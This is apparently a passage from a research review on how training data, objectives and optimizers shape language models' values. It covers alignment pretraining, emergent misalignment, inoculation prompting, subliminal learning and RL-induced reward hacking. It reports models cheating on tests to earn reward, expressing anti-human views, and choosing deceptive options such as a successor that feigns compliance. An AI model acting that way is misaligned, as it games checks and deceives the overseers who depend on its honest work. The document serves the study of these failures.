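Each learner was a simple agent with fixed representations taken from one of 20 language or text-embedding models. For 1,000 rounds, the agent chose among 25 of the actions, ten at a time, and received a reward close to the human score for each choice. It then chose among the other 25 without further learning, estimating the score of each new action from the scores of similar actions it had tried.

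Suppose stealing the quarter scored 10, buying the coffee scored 80, and the agent is considering refusing to pay a taxi driver. If the agent judges similarity as humans do, it might treat the refusal as 90% like the theft and 10% like the purchase, and so guess a score of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 80 = 17. An agent that judged similarity by the length of the descriptions would treat the refusal as closer to the purchase and might guess 66.

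The more closely a model's similarities matched human ones, the better the agent did on new actions. The rank correlation with average morality score was 0.63. It was positive for eight of the other nine qualities, ranging from 0.23 for enjoyability to 0.61 for integrity. The exception was how difficult an action is, which Wynn and colleagues suggest depends too much on the individual. When they moved each model's similarities gradually towards the human ones, performance improved for every model. This is better evidence of a causal effect than the correlation, since the models also differ in general quality.

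In the experiment, the reward came from outside the agent, and the representation only affected how well the agent extended that reward to new actions. Human-like concepts would therefore make the reverse of human morality just as easy to learn. In the taxi example, if theft scored 90 and buying coffee scored 20, the same similarities would give a guess of 83, which is as far above the midpoint as 17 is below it.

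A control experiment rewarded agents for choosing the action with the longest description, a goal that nobody holds. Agents that judged similarity as humans do averaged 70 out of 100 during learning, compared with 80 for agents that judged it by length. On new actions, the agents with human similarity judgments scored only 48, compared with 71 when the reward was human morality. Human concepts therefore favour goals that people can easily state in those concepts, including terrible ones.

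Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)". When they gave the task to nine chatbots, its correlation with reward shrank to 0.1, largely because the chatbots almost never chose an immoral action. Post-training had probably already taught them what the experiment was meant to teach. More human-like concepts don't always speed up learning, either. The 2023 work on few-shot learning found a U-shaped relationship: models with high or low similarity to people learned better from a few examples than models in between.

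### Language models that share a map

The water example was constructed so that identical representations led to different choices. Usama and Chang looked for something similar in real language models. They split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer a question correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

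The models were also more alike on questions where they gave different answers (0.951) than on questions where they gave the same one (0.906). They partly shared information about whether an answer would be right, since a classifier trained on one model was 66% accurate on another, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate. Removing the part of the models' activity that carried this information changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a test with more questions.

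Usama and Chang conclude that the models share a way of perceiving questions but not a way of reasoning about them. Models with similar activity often answered differently, which supports part of this conclusion. The size of the drop in CKA is less certain. Another comparison in the same paper gives 0.917 for deep layers, so the figure of 0.274 seems to depend on where the split is made. One of the main patterns was that models were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong, but on mathematics they were more alike on questions that most got right. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, which fits the idea that a harder constraint leaves fewer solutions. None of the questions tested the models' goals.

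Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) test values more directly in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. For each value, they found a direction in a model's activity by contrasting responses that supported the value with responses that opposed it, much as Yu and colleagues did for moral concerns. They then compared the directions to map which values the model represents as similar. They did this for four base models from two families, each prepared in two ways. The maps had an average rank correlation of 0.84.

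Liu and colleagues also trained copies of each model to follow one value each, then tested them on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflicted. The training consistently moved each copy towards its target value, so models with nearly the same map ended up following different values.

Training a model on one value also changed how far it followed others. The similarity between two values on the map predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.45, where the highest possible for a prediction of this kind was 0.89. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had a correlation of only 0.05. Representations therefore affect which values tend to change together, even though they don't determine which ones a model adopts. All four models are transformers trained on large and probably overlapping collections of text, which may be part of the reason their maps agree.

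### What an entailment would need

Even if a system accurately represents what people value, it doesn't follow that the system pursues those things. The argument from concepts to goals also needs an explanation of why the system's readout would give positive weight to what people want and negative weight to what they fear.

One candidate is the claim that understanding a value is enough to motivate a learner to act on it. This would also defeat Bostrom's thesis, but it is implausible as a general rule, because a confidence trickster can understand his victim and cheat him anyway. A defender could reply that the trickster doesn't fully grasp the concept of cruelty, because part of grasping it is recoiling from it. That makes the claim true by definition, but makes it much harder to show that a network has the concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) draws on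 philosophers who hold that what an internal state represents depends partly on the systems that use it. On that view, similarity scores alone can't establish what a state represents. Evidence that a network had the full concept of cruelty would have to include evidence of how it acts, which the argument was supposed to predict.

Viteri suggests that selection for competence also selects for human goals. This is plausible for honesty towards equals who can retaliate, but much less plausible for concern for those who can't. He also acknowledges that this selection would come too late to affect the first powerful systems.

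Sharing human goals most plausibly also requires training that connects the concepts to action in the right way. Shared concepts make this far easier. Suppose a system has 1,000 relevant concepts and its goal is to increase or decrease one of them. There are then 2,000 possible goals, and 11 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the right one. A single question separates the two water managers. A system without the concepts would have to learn them and the goal together, which would take far more examples.

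Real goals combine many concepts, however, and some different goals lead to the same answer on every question that trainers ask. An assistant that cares about a forgery's victim, for example, may answer just as one that only avoids punishment does. Inferring shared goals from shared concepts therefore requires the extra premise that training rules out every such rival goal, or that something else in the learner favours the intended one. This premise can be true of a particular system, and it is more likely to hold in situations like those in training than in new ones. But it concerns the data, objective and learning rule that shaped the readout, so evidence about shared concepts cannot establish it.

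## From 2023: changing the training data to change a model's values

When the training examples fit more than one goal, the obvious remedy is to change the training data. Some researchers change the text a model learns from before post-training, as Korbak and colleagues did in 2023 when they built human preferences into pretraining. Others change the much smaller sets of examples used to fine-tune a finished model.

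### Pretraining on text about AI

Web text about AI ranges from science fiction about murderous machines to technical papers on deception. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model learns from such text how an AI is expected to behave, and then behaves that way. They compared four models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion weights each. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents.

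One model learned from ordinary text. Another learned from text filtered with a list of blocked words, which removed most documents about AI and hostile machines (about 9% of the pretraining text). These were replaced with other documents from the collection. The last two models learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news reports, lectures and film plots, written by other language models. One model's synthetic documents showed AIs misbehaving in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

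The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model must design its own successor, and can make it either pursue the developers' goals or be loyal to the model's own values while it appears to comply. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents covered only the scenarios in the article questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The textbook questions therefore test whether the effect spreads to other scenarios.

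Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which used 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Change to the pretraining text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained model, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% | 35% |
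| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. Post-training narrowed the gap between the top and bottom rows from 36 points to 22. Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has a clear representation of it.

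The timing of the data also mattered. When the researchers put 500 million tokens of synthetic text, about a tenth as much as before, at the very end of base training, the misaligned share rose to 74% if the text showed AIs misbehaving and fell to 1% if it showed them behaving well. The model trained on misbehaving AIs was still more misaligned after post-training (46%, against 35% for ordinary text). So the strong form of the claim has to count the order of the data as part of the dataset. But the researchers trained each version of the model only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

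### What the questions can show

Guessing would score 50%, so the base model trained on ordinary text, which scored 45%, had little preference either way. Tice and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when its instructions called it helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when they told it to answer as a misaligned AI would. The questions therefore have a recognizable bad answer. A low score shows how a model predicts the character it is playing would act, and different instructions can change that character.

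A low score therefore can't show how a model would act. Testing its actions requires tools and long tasks, which models with 6.9 billion weights can't handle. Tice and colleagues say their scores reflect propensities rather than actions the models carried out.

The change was also fairly narrow. Scores for broad personality traits such as openness and agreeableness hardly differed between the models. Old novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion had a much smaller effect than documents about the dilemmas in the test, and Tice and colleagues think this may be mainly because those documents resemble the test questions. The textbook questions only partly address this worry, because the same model wrote them in the same format and on similar themes.

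### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow fault can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code that contained security holes, the models began to express anti-human views, among other things, on questions unrelated to programming. The effect did not appear when the training data contained the same code but the requests explained that it was for teaching.

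Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced the insecure-code result and found no such effect from a control dataset of similar examples without the fault. They also got some broad misalignment from harmless data, by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Answers that expressed popular tastes didn't cause it.

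Good pretraining data did not prevent later fine-tuning from making models misaligned. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mix was consistently safer than the others. The model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs recommended "absolute censorship" after the financial training, when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

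Researchers usually measure the effect by having another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the misaligned share ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on each of two odd but harmless datasets, and 5.9% and 4.5% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A rate of 5% after training on insecure code would therefore be little evidence that the model had learned anything from the code's insecurity. Many studies also use only about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten.

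*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to narrow fine-tuning eroding the alignment that post-training had produced. This would explain why strange but harmless data have some effect. It doesn't easily explain the teaching result, because both datasets contained the same insecure answers, which should have eroded the same alignment in each case.

The insecure-code data are consistent with both a model that is malicious in general and one that is careless only when writing code, so something else in training must help determine which develops.

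### The same answers after a different request

The teaching result suggests a way to control what a model learns from bad examples. Tan and colleagues train the model on these examples with a short added instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. They call this inoculation prompting.

In the simplest test, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers to mathematics questions, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, it learned to do both. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training but still often used capitals. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the trained model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish half carried an instruction to speak Spanish, it learned to answer in French.

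The same method works on emergent misalignment. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples greatly reduced the model's misaligned answers to other questions, though it still wrote insecure code. Instructions that didn't mention the unwanted trait didn't have this effect. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole.

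Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that a model is playing a decent assistant rather than a malicious one, and that the malicious one is four times as likely to write unexplained insecure code. Five examples of such code make the odds about 10 to 1 that the model is playing the malicious assistant. If the request gives a reason for the insecure code, both assistants are equally likely to write it, and the odds stay at 99 to 1.

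Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the method on four other faults in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. One was reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights entirely on programs that passed the one visible test by cheating. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than before training. It had presumably learned the form of a program from these examples without learning to cheat.

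The method is sensitive to wording. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well and "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much worse. Instructions that drew out more of the fault before training usually gave better protection (correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases), but some faults are hard to draw out. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the usual instructions often failed to draw out bad advice or broad misalignment, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment.

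In all these experiments, the researchers kept the answers the same and changed only the text before them. That text is part of the training data, so the results support the view that data shape values. But they rule out a simple version in which a model copies the dispositions its examples display. What a model learns from an action also depends on what it already associates with the context. Tan and colleagues showed this by teaching a model an invented fact about how a certain assistant behaves. An instruction that relied on this fact protected the model only after the model had learned it.

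Documents can change these associations too. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic in which MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to reward hack became broadly misaligned. The broad misalignment disappeared when they first trained the model on documents that broke the link between reward hacking and bad character.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

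Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may now name the cat much more often than before.

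Cloud and colleagues found this mainly when teacher and student had started from the same or closely matching weights. A model with one adjustable weight, w, shows why the starting point could matter. Its number output equals w, and its liking for cats equals 3w. The student starts with w = 1, and the teacher is a copy with w = 1.2. Training the student only on the teacher's numbers raises w to 1.2, which raises its liking for cats from 3 to 3.6. If another student's starting weights linked w to dogs instead, training on the same numbers would increase its liking for dogs.

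The general argument takes one line of algebra. Let the teacher's weights be the student's plus a small change Δ, and let J be the table that shows how each output on the number task responds to each weight. The student's error is then about JΔ, and with squared error, a gradient step of size η changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The agreement between this step and Δ is

ΔᵀηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²,

which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any task therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. If the two had started from unrelated weights, most of the student's error would come from that difference, and correcting it would have no reason to produce a liking for cats.

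Training on the same list of numbers gives one model a preference for cats and leaves another unchanged, which counts directly against the claim that only the dataset matters. A defender could reply that a pretrained model's weights are a product of data, so the full dataset includes the pretraining text. This reply holds only if models that start from different random weights and learn from the same text respond alike to the numbers.

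It can't explain what Nief and colleagues found, because they held the starting model and the numbers fixed. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The addition is the product of two thin matrices, and their shared width, the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. Before training, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights had an 8.9% chance of naming the wolf. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the chance was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. A liking for cats passed on best at rank 8, and a liking for dolphins didn't pass on at all. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights in the ordinary way.

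The effect was also easy to lose. The rank-32 model named the wolf 50% of the time with the system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) used in its training, but only 13% of the time with an empty one. Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning a fragile artifact and an unstable way to pass on behaviour. The fragility makes it less worrying in practice, but it is further evidence against the strong form of the claim, because how often the trait appeared depended on a setting other than the data.

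### Documents against later examples

Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning in post-training, although the largest developers now use a great deal of it. OpenAI followed up their work in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). According to a summary in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), the benefits tended to disappear when the models were trained to reason, and the models showed no clear improvement in realistic chats and tasks. The same summary reports a more favourable result from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow improved its behaviour on tasks unlike those in training, and the gains could survive reinforcement learning.

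Baines and colleagues looked for the conditions that lead to each of these outcomes, using models with up to 110 billion weights. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can either follow a charter that divides the work among qualified crews or choose the cheapest crew. They trained some models on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 example assignments in which both motives lead to the same choice of crew.

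The examples fit both motives, but the largest model's choices depended on which documents it had been trained on earlier. When the charter and the price favored different crews, it chose the charter's crew 90% of the time if those documents were about the charter, and the cheapest crew 92% of the time if they were about profit. This is good evidence that earlier text can determine what a model chooses when later examples fit more than one motive.

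Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive cut the charter model's rate from 90% to 13% and the profit model's from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the charter model that had seen the 164 examples still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as the one that hadn't, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change in its behaviour.

The documents also helped less with clauses that the fine-tuning examples didn't illustrate. Those examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, training on the documents raised the largest model's success rate from 19% to 53%, but a model with 27 billion weights improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' worked examples of these two clauses with general descriptions.

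The documents had even less influence when models were trained with reinforcement learning instead of example answers. Their effect on charter-following dropped from 34% to 8% in a model that answered without written reasoning. Models that wrote out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.

Most of these results come from single runs in one simple, invented setting. Baines and colleagues used public methods and expect large developers to have better ones, which could explain the better results at Anthropic.

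### Data effects next to ordinary post-training

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, post-training lowered the share of misaligned answers from the model trained on ordinary text by 10 points, from 45% to 35%. On the same questions, adding documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up 1% of the pretraining text, lowered the share by 36 points before any post-training.

The comparison puts post-training at a slight disadvantage, because its safety examples mostly concerned toxic language and requests for dangerous help, while the questions were about deception and the pursuit of power. OLMo 3, a model of similar size, went through a fuller version of the same post-training that included reinforcement learning. It scored 15% without any special documents, close to the 13% scored by the model trained with them. Its pretraining text was also different, so post-training may not explain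 the whole result.

Post-training that targets the right traits can also have broad effects. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved dozens of measures of good behaviour, including some on subjects the training didn't cover. But MacDiarmid and colleagues found that standard alignment training made their reward-hacking models safe in chats but left them misaligned when they carried out tasks.

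Baines and colleagues found the opposite order of importance from Tice and colleagues, with 164 late examples outweighing 190 million tokens of documents. In both studies, later training had more effect, as did text that closely resembled the test. Baines and colleagues also compared data with data, because fine-tuning on example answers has the same objective as pretraining, predicting the next token. Training on preferences or rewards changes both the objective and the data, so comparing special documents with a full course of post-training can't show whether the data or the objective mattered more.

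## From 2022: changing the objective or the learning algorithm to change a model's values

Experiments that change the objective or the optimizer while keeping the data nearly fixed can separate influences that ordinary post-training mixes together. They are relevant to a dispute that began with evidence about how humans acquired their values.

### Evolution, lifetime learning and AI

Evolution favoured genes that left more descendants, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible. Some researchers see this as a warning that an AI may not care about the objective that shaped it, however long it is trained. In 2022 Quintin Pope replied that evolution is a poor guide to AI, and that a person's learning within one lifetime is a much better one.

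His main reason is that evolution shapes values only indirectly. It selects genes that build a brain with a learning process and reward circuits, and the brain then acquires values from experience. Training changes a network's weights directly, as a person's learning changes the connections in the brain. Scientists also have far more evidence about learning, because they can study billions of people who have learned from different experiences, whereas the human species evolved only once.

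Pope adds that evolution could never have made people value reproductive success itself. Selection works only on differences, and early humans couldn't differ in how much they valued reproductive success because none of them had the concept. People value things they do have concepts of. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably wouldn't want a future without them, even after becoming very powerful. Pope doesn't claim that people value reward itself, since most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed a relative.

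His account includes the learning process, the reward circuits and the environment. A commenter on an AI safety forum went further and inferred from similarities between brains and deep networks that data matter far more for human values than the algorithm, optimizer or architecture. The evidence from people doesn't support that inference, because their reward circuits and learning processes vary too little for comparisons between people to reveal their effect. Differences in experience may explain much of how people's values differ, even if the shared circuits explain why people value food, company or their children at all.

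### An innate judge of birdsong

Steven Byrnes holds that values depend on the reward function, which turns events into rewards, and on the kind of reinforcement learning that uses it. He starts from the proposal, in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, that over 90% of the brain's volume, including the cortex, is at first as useless as a network with random weights and has to learn everything it does. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. In mice, for example, one brainstem circuit detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run.

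Byrnes stresses that learning from scratch doesn't mean that the environment determines what an animal learns. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but doesn't encode how to sing one. The bird's learning system tries out sounds until the song meets the brainstem's innate standard. Two such birds could have the same learning algorithm and grow up in the same environment, but sing differently because their innate standards differ.

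The kind of reinforcement learning matters because a reward has to become attached to the right concept. If programmers want an AI to try to cure Alzheimer's disease, they need to refer to a concept somewhere in a large learned structure that they can't easily read. An algorithm that credits a reward to the last action will strengthen something different from one that credits it to the plan behind that action. Byrnes is writing about AI that learns as a brain does, so his argument applies to today's language models mainly where developers train them with rewards.

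### Five objectives for learning from the same text

Researchers can vary a language model's objective in a way they cannot with evolution or childhood. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared standard next-word prediction with five alternatives that used an automatic score for every sentence or line of code. Depending on the task, the score measured offensiveness, personal information such as email addresses, or breaches of a style guide for Python code.

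| Objective | What happens to text with a low score |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Training skips documents with a low average score |
| Conditional training | A marker before each sentence labels it good or bad, and users later ask for text that follows the "good" marker |
| Unlikelihood | Training lowers the probability of the words in the sentence |
| Reward-weighted regression | The sentence counts for less |
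| Advantage-weighted regression | Each word counts for less if the score falls short of the model's own estimate |

All the models had 124 million weights and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. A classifier gave samples from the standard model an average 1.41% probability of being toxic, compared with 0.11% after conditional training. Conditional training gave the best balance between good behaviour and ability, though it did worse on a test of writing code. Filtering also reduced unwanted text, but it harmed ability more than conditional training did on two of the three tasks. The two weighted objectives helped only slightly.

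The timing of the new objectives also mattered. Korbak and colleagues trained some models by standard prediction first and switched to the new objectives for the last half or the last tenth of training. On personal information, the best of these models scored 0.0018 and 0.0023, while conditional training from the start scored 0.0013 (lower is better). All the models remained open to attack, and their scores kept getting worse over ten rounds in which another language model searched for prompts that drew out bad text.

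The experiment shows how hard it is to separate changes to the objective from changes to the data. Filtering is formally a change of objective, but in practice it deletes documents. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's contribution by e^(R/β), where R is its score and β sets how much the score matters. With β = 0.5, a harmless sentence with R = 0 has a weight of 1 and an offensive one with R = −1 has a weight of 0.14. Training on about seven copies of each harmless sentence and one copy of each offensive sentence would have nearly the same effect. Conditional training is ordinary prediction on text with extra labels. Only unlikelihood, which pushes probabilities down directly, has no simple equivalent in data.

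Later work continued with changes to the data. Google added markers to only a fraction of the pretraining text for its PaLM 2 language model and still got good results on toxicity, and Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AIs without changing the objective. Korbak and colleagues measured what kind of text a small model produced, which is closer to a habit of speech than a value.

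### The same preferences under three algorithms

Developers usually train an assistant in two steps after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate example answers, and preference optimization then trains it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that models expressed during both steps. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the subject.

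Fine-tuning set most of the opinions, and did so early. Among the relevant examples, 72% were neutral in WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 67% were supportive in Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions. On immigration, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer rose by 0.38 after training on WildChat and by 0.01 after training on Alpaca. The objective was the same, so the difference came from the data. But WildChat's neutrality probably reflects how OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5, so the data already reflected another model's objective.

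Preference optimization with two popular datasets then changed little. Bhatia and colleagues suspected the data, because the better and worse answers in these sets differed mostly in style. They therefore wrote 9,453 prompts' worth of new pairs, with one answer for a position and one against it, and tried three algorithms:

- PPO trains a separate model to predict people's preferences, then raises the language model's predicted reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model. KL divergence measures how far one set of predicted probabilities has moved from another.
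- DPO raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, compared with the starting model's probabilities.
- SimPO drops the starting model from the formula and stops pushing hard once the better answer is ahead by a fixed margin.

When the preferred answers supported immigration, the measured change towards support in the small Llama model was 0.53 with DPO, 0.15 with SimPO and 0.00 with PPO. PPO produced larger changes with a smaller β. The preference data were the same each time, so the data alone don't determine the outcome. But all three algorithms use gradients from backpropagation and differ in what they optimize, so this is evidence about objectives more than learning rules. The answers are also only stated opinions, which had no consequences for the model.

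A test at much larger scale also points to fine-tuning data. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports that pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, given only supervised fine-tuning, scored much like the released models on moral dilemmas, refusals and cheating at programming tasks. The released models had also been through reinforcement learning. The team limits the claim to Gemini. Its next report, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, adds that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. So fine-tuning can produce a trait even when the trait is hard to find in particular examples.

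### Why broad misalignment is easier to learn

Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow fault makes it behave badly in general, gives a clearer test of the objective. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of questions unrelated to medicine.

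They then tried to train the model to give bad advice only about medicine. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data, and with less than that it learned neither the medical fault nor the broad misalignment properly. They succeeded by changing the objective. Alongside the usual loss on the bad medical advice, they penalized KL divergence from the original chat model on questions about other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

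This comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the penalty requires its own set of texts. But those texts included both good and bad advice, and the model wasn't trained to imitate either. They were used only to mark where its predictions should stay the same.

The broad solution was easier to reach because it had a lower loss on the medical examples, even after Turner, Soligo and colleagues rescaled both solutions to their best size. It also needed a smaller change to the weights, and its loss rose more slowly when they added random noise. When they continued training a narrowly misaligned model without the penalty, it became broadly misaligned.

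Surprisingly, a model that misbehaves everywhere does better on medical examples than one that misbehaves only on them. In the discussion of the work, one of the team suggested that the narrow model has to recognize medical questions before it gives bad advice, and that each failure adds a lot to its loss. Suppose the broad model always gives the bad word a probability of 0.5, so its loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The narrow model gives the bad word a probability of 0.6 on 95% of questions but only 0.001 on the 5% that it fails to recognize. Its average loss is 0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 6.91 = 0.83, which is higher than the broad model's even though it did better on 95% of questions.

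Another commenter objected that large models can easily tell when a question is medical. Training might instead favor a simpler policy because it finds a good version of that policy sooner. The team hasn't settled the question, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still calls the cause of such broad generalization contested.

The broad solution has the lower loss, so it is the best solution under the ordinary objective, and the penalty changes which solution is best. In the two-weight example, by contrast, the data and objective left several equally good solutions open. The broad solution's advantage also depends on pretraining, which had already given the model a compact way to represent misbehaviour in general.

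When the penalty was too weak, the model gave no misaligned answers, but broad misalignment appeared once the researchers scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning. The model had learned to be broadly misaligned, and the penalty had only suppressed this behavior. Adequate scores on the general questions would not have revealed the problem.

### Changing the optimizer

Changing the path through training may not avoid a broad solution if that solution has a lower loss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the step size. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had better alignment scores at an equal or lower training loss. The differences in score shrank towards zero as they tested the models on more questions. Usually, the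 better a model had learned the bad advice, the worse it behaved elsewhere.

Changing the optimizer had a much larger effect. A 2026 sweep over several Qwen3 models varied the optimizer, dataset and batch size. The optimizer mattered most, with a sevenfold spread in the rate of misaligned answers. Muon tended to produce less misalignment and SGD more. Model size hardly mattered, and this also held with Adam across 12 models from three families, ranging from 1 billion to 235 billion weights.

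The sweep also addressed the objection that some optimizers had simply learned less. For a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, the final training loss predicted alignment well, and the optimizer accounted for nearly all the remaining variation. After long training, the optimizer predicted alignment better than the loss did.

This is the strongest evidence that a learning rule can change something close to a model's values. Swapping the optimizer had a larger effect than swapping the dataset, which contradicts even the weak form of the claim within the range of this sweep. But that range was narrow, because the sweep covered only supervised fine-tuning and the datasets were presumably all of the kind that causes misalignment. A harmless control dataset would have changed the misalignment rate far more than any optimizer. Gupta and colleagues also found that the rate depends on the judge and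 cut-offs.

Small features of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure models of misalignment almost at once. Much of this effect came from a difference in answer length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A comparison of optimizers would need the same kind of check.

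Optimizers affect other outcomes that people care about. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that, in image classifiers, the optimizer influenced the accuracy gap between groups of people more consistently than model size or batch size did. SGD gave smaller gaps on photographs of celebrities, while Adam did better on a set of skin images. These gaps, which average accuracy can hide, aren't values, because the classifier doesn't choose between outcomes.

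### When the learner makes its own data

In most of the experiments above, the training text existed before training began. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then produces the next batch of answers.

Suppose a programming assistant cheats on 1% of its attempts. Cheating always passes the test, while honest work passes half the time. If the assistant learns to imitate only the attempts that passed, the odds of cheating double each round, from 1:99 to 2:99 to 4:99 and so on. After ten rounds it cheats 91% of the time. An assistant that began by cheating once in 10,000 attempts would be at 9% after ten rounds, and one that never cheated would never start. All three have the same tasks, reward and learning rule, but they learn from different examples because they behaved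 differently at the start. Pope makes a similar point about early humans, that a reward can't strengthen a thought nobody has.

The models that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied in 2025, which learned reward hacking during reinforcement learning, are a real case of this. They were rewarded for passing results, their own attempts included cheating, and the successful cheating became part of what they learned from. Broad misalignment followed, although the reward wasn't designed to produce it. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also found broad misalignment after reinforcement learning on reasoning models, so the effect isn't limited to imitating examples that people chose.

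The answers a model is rewarded for depend on the reward, the algorithm and the model's early behaviour. Another copy of the model, trained on a record of those answers, might well end up with much the same values. Someone who called that record the dataset could then claim that data determine values. The claim would be close to true, but it would not help a developer much in deciding what to change, because getting different data would mean changing the reward, the algorithm or the early behaviour.

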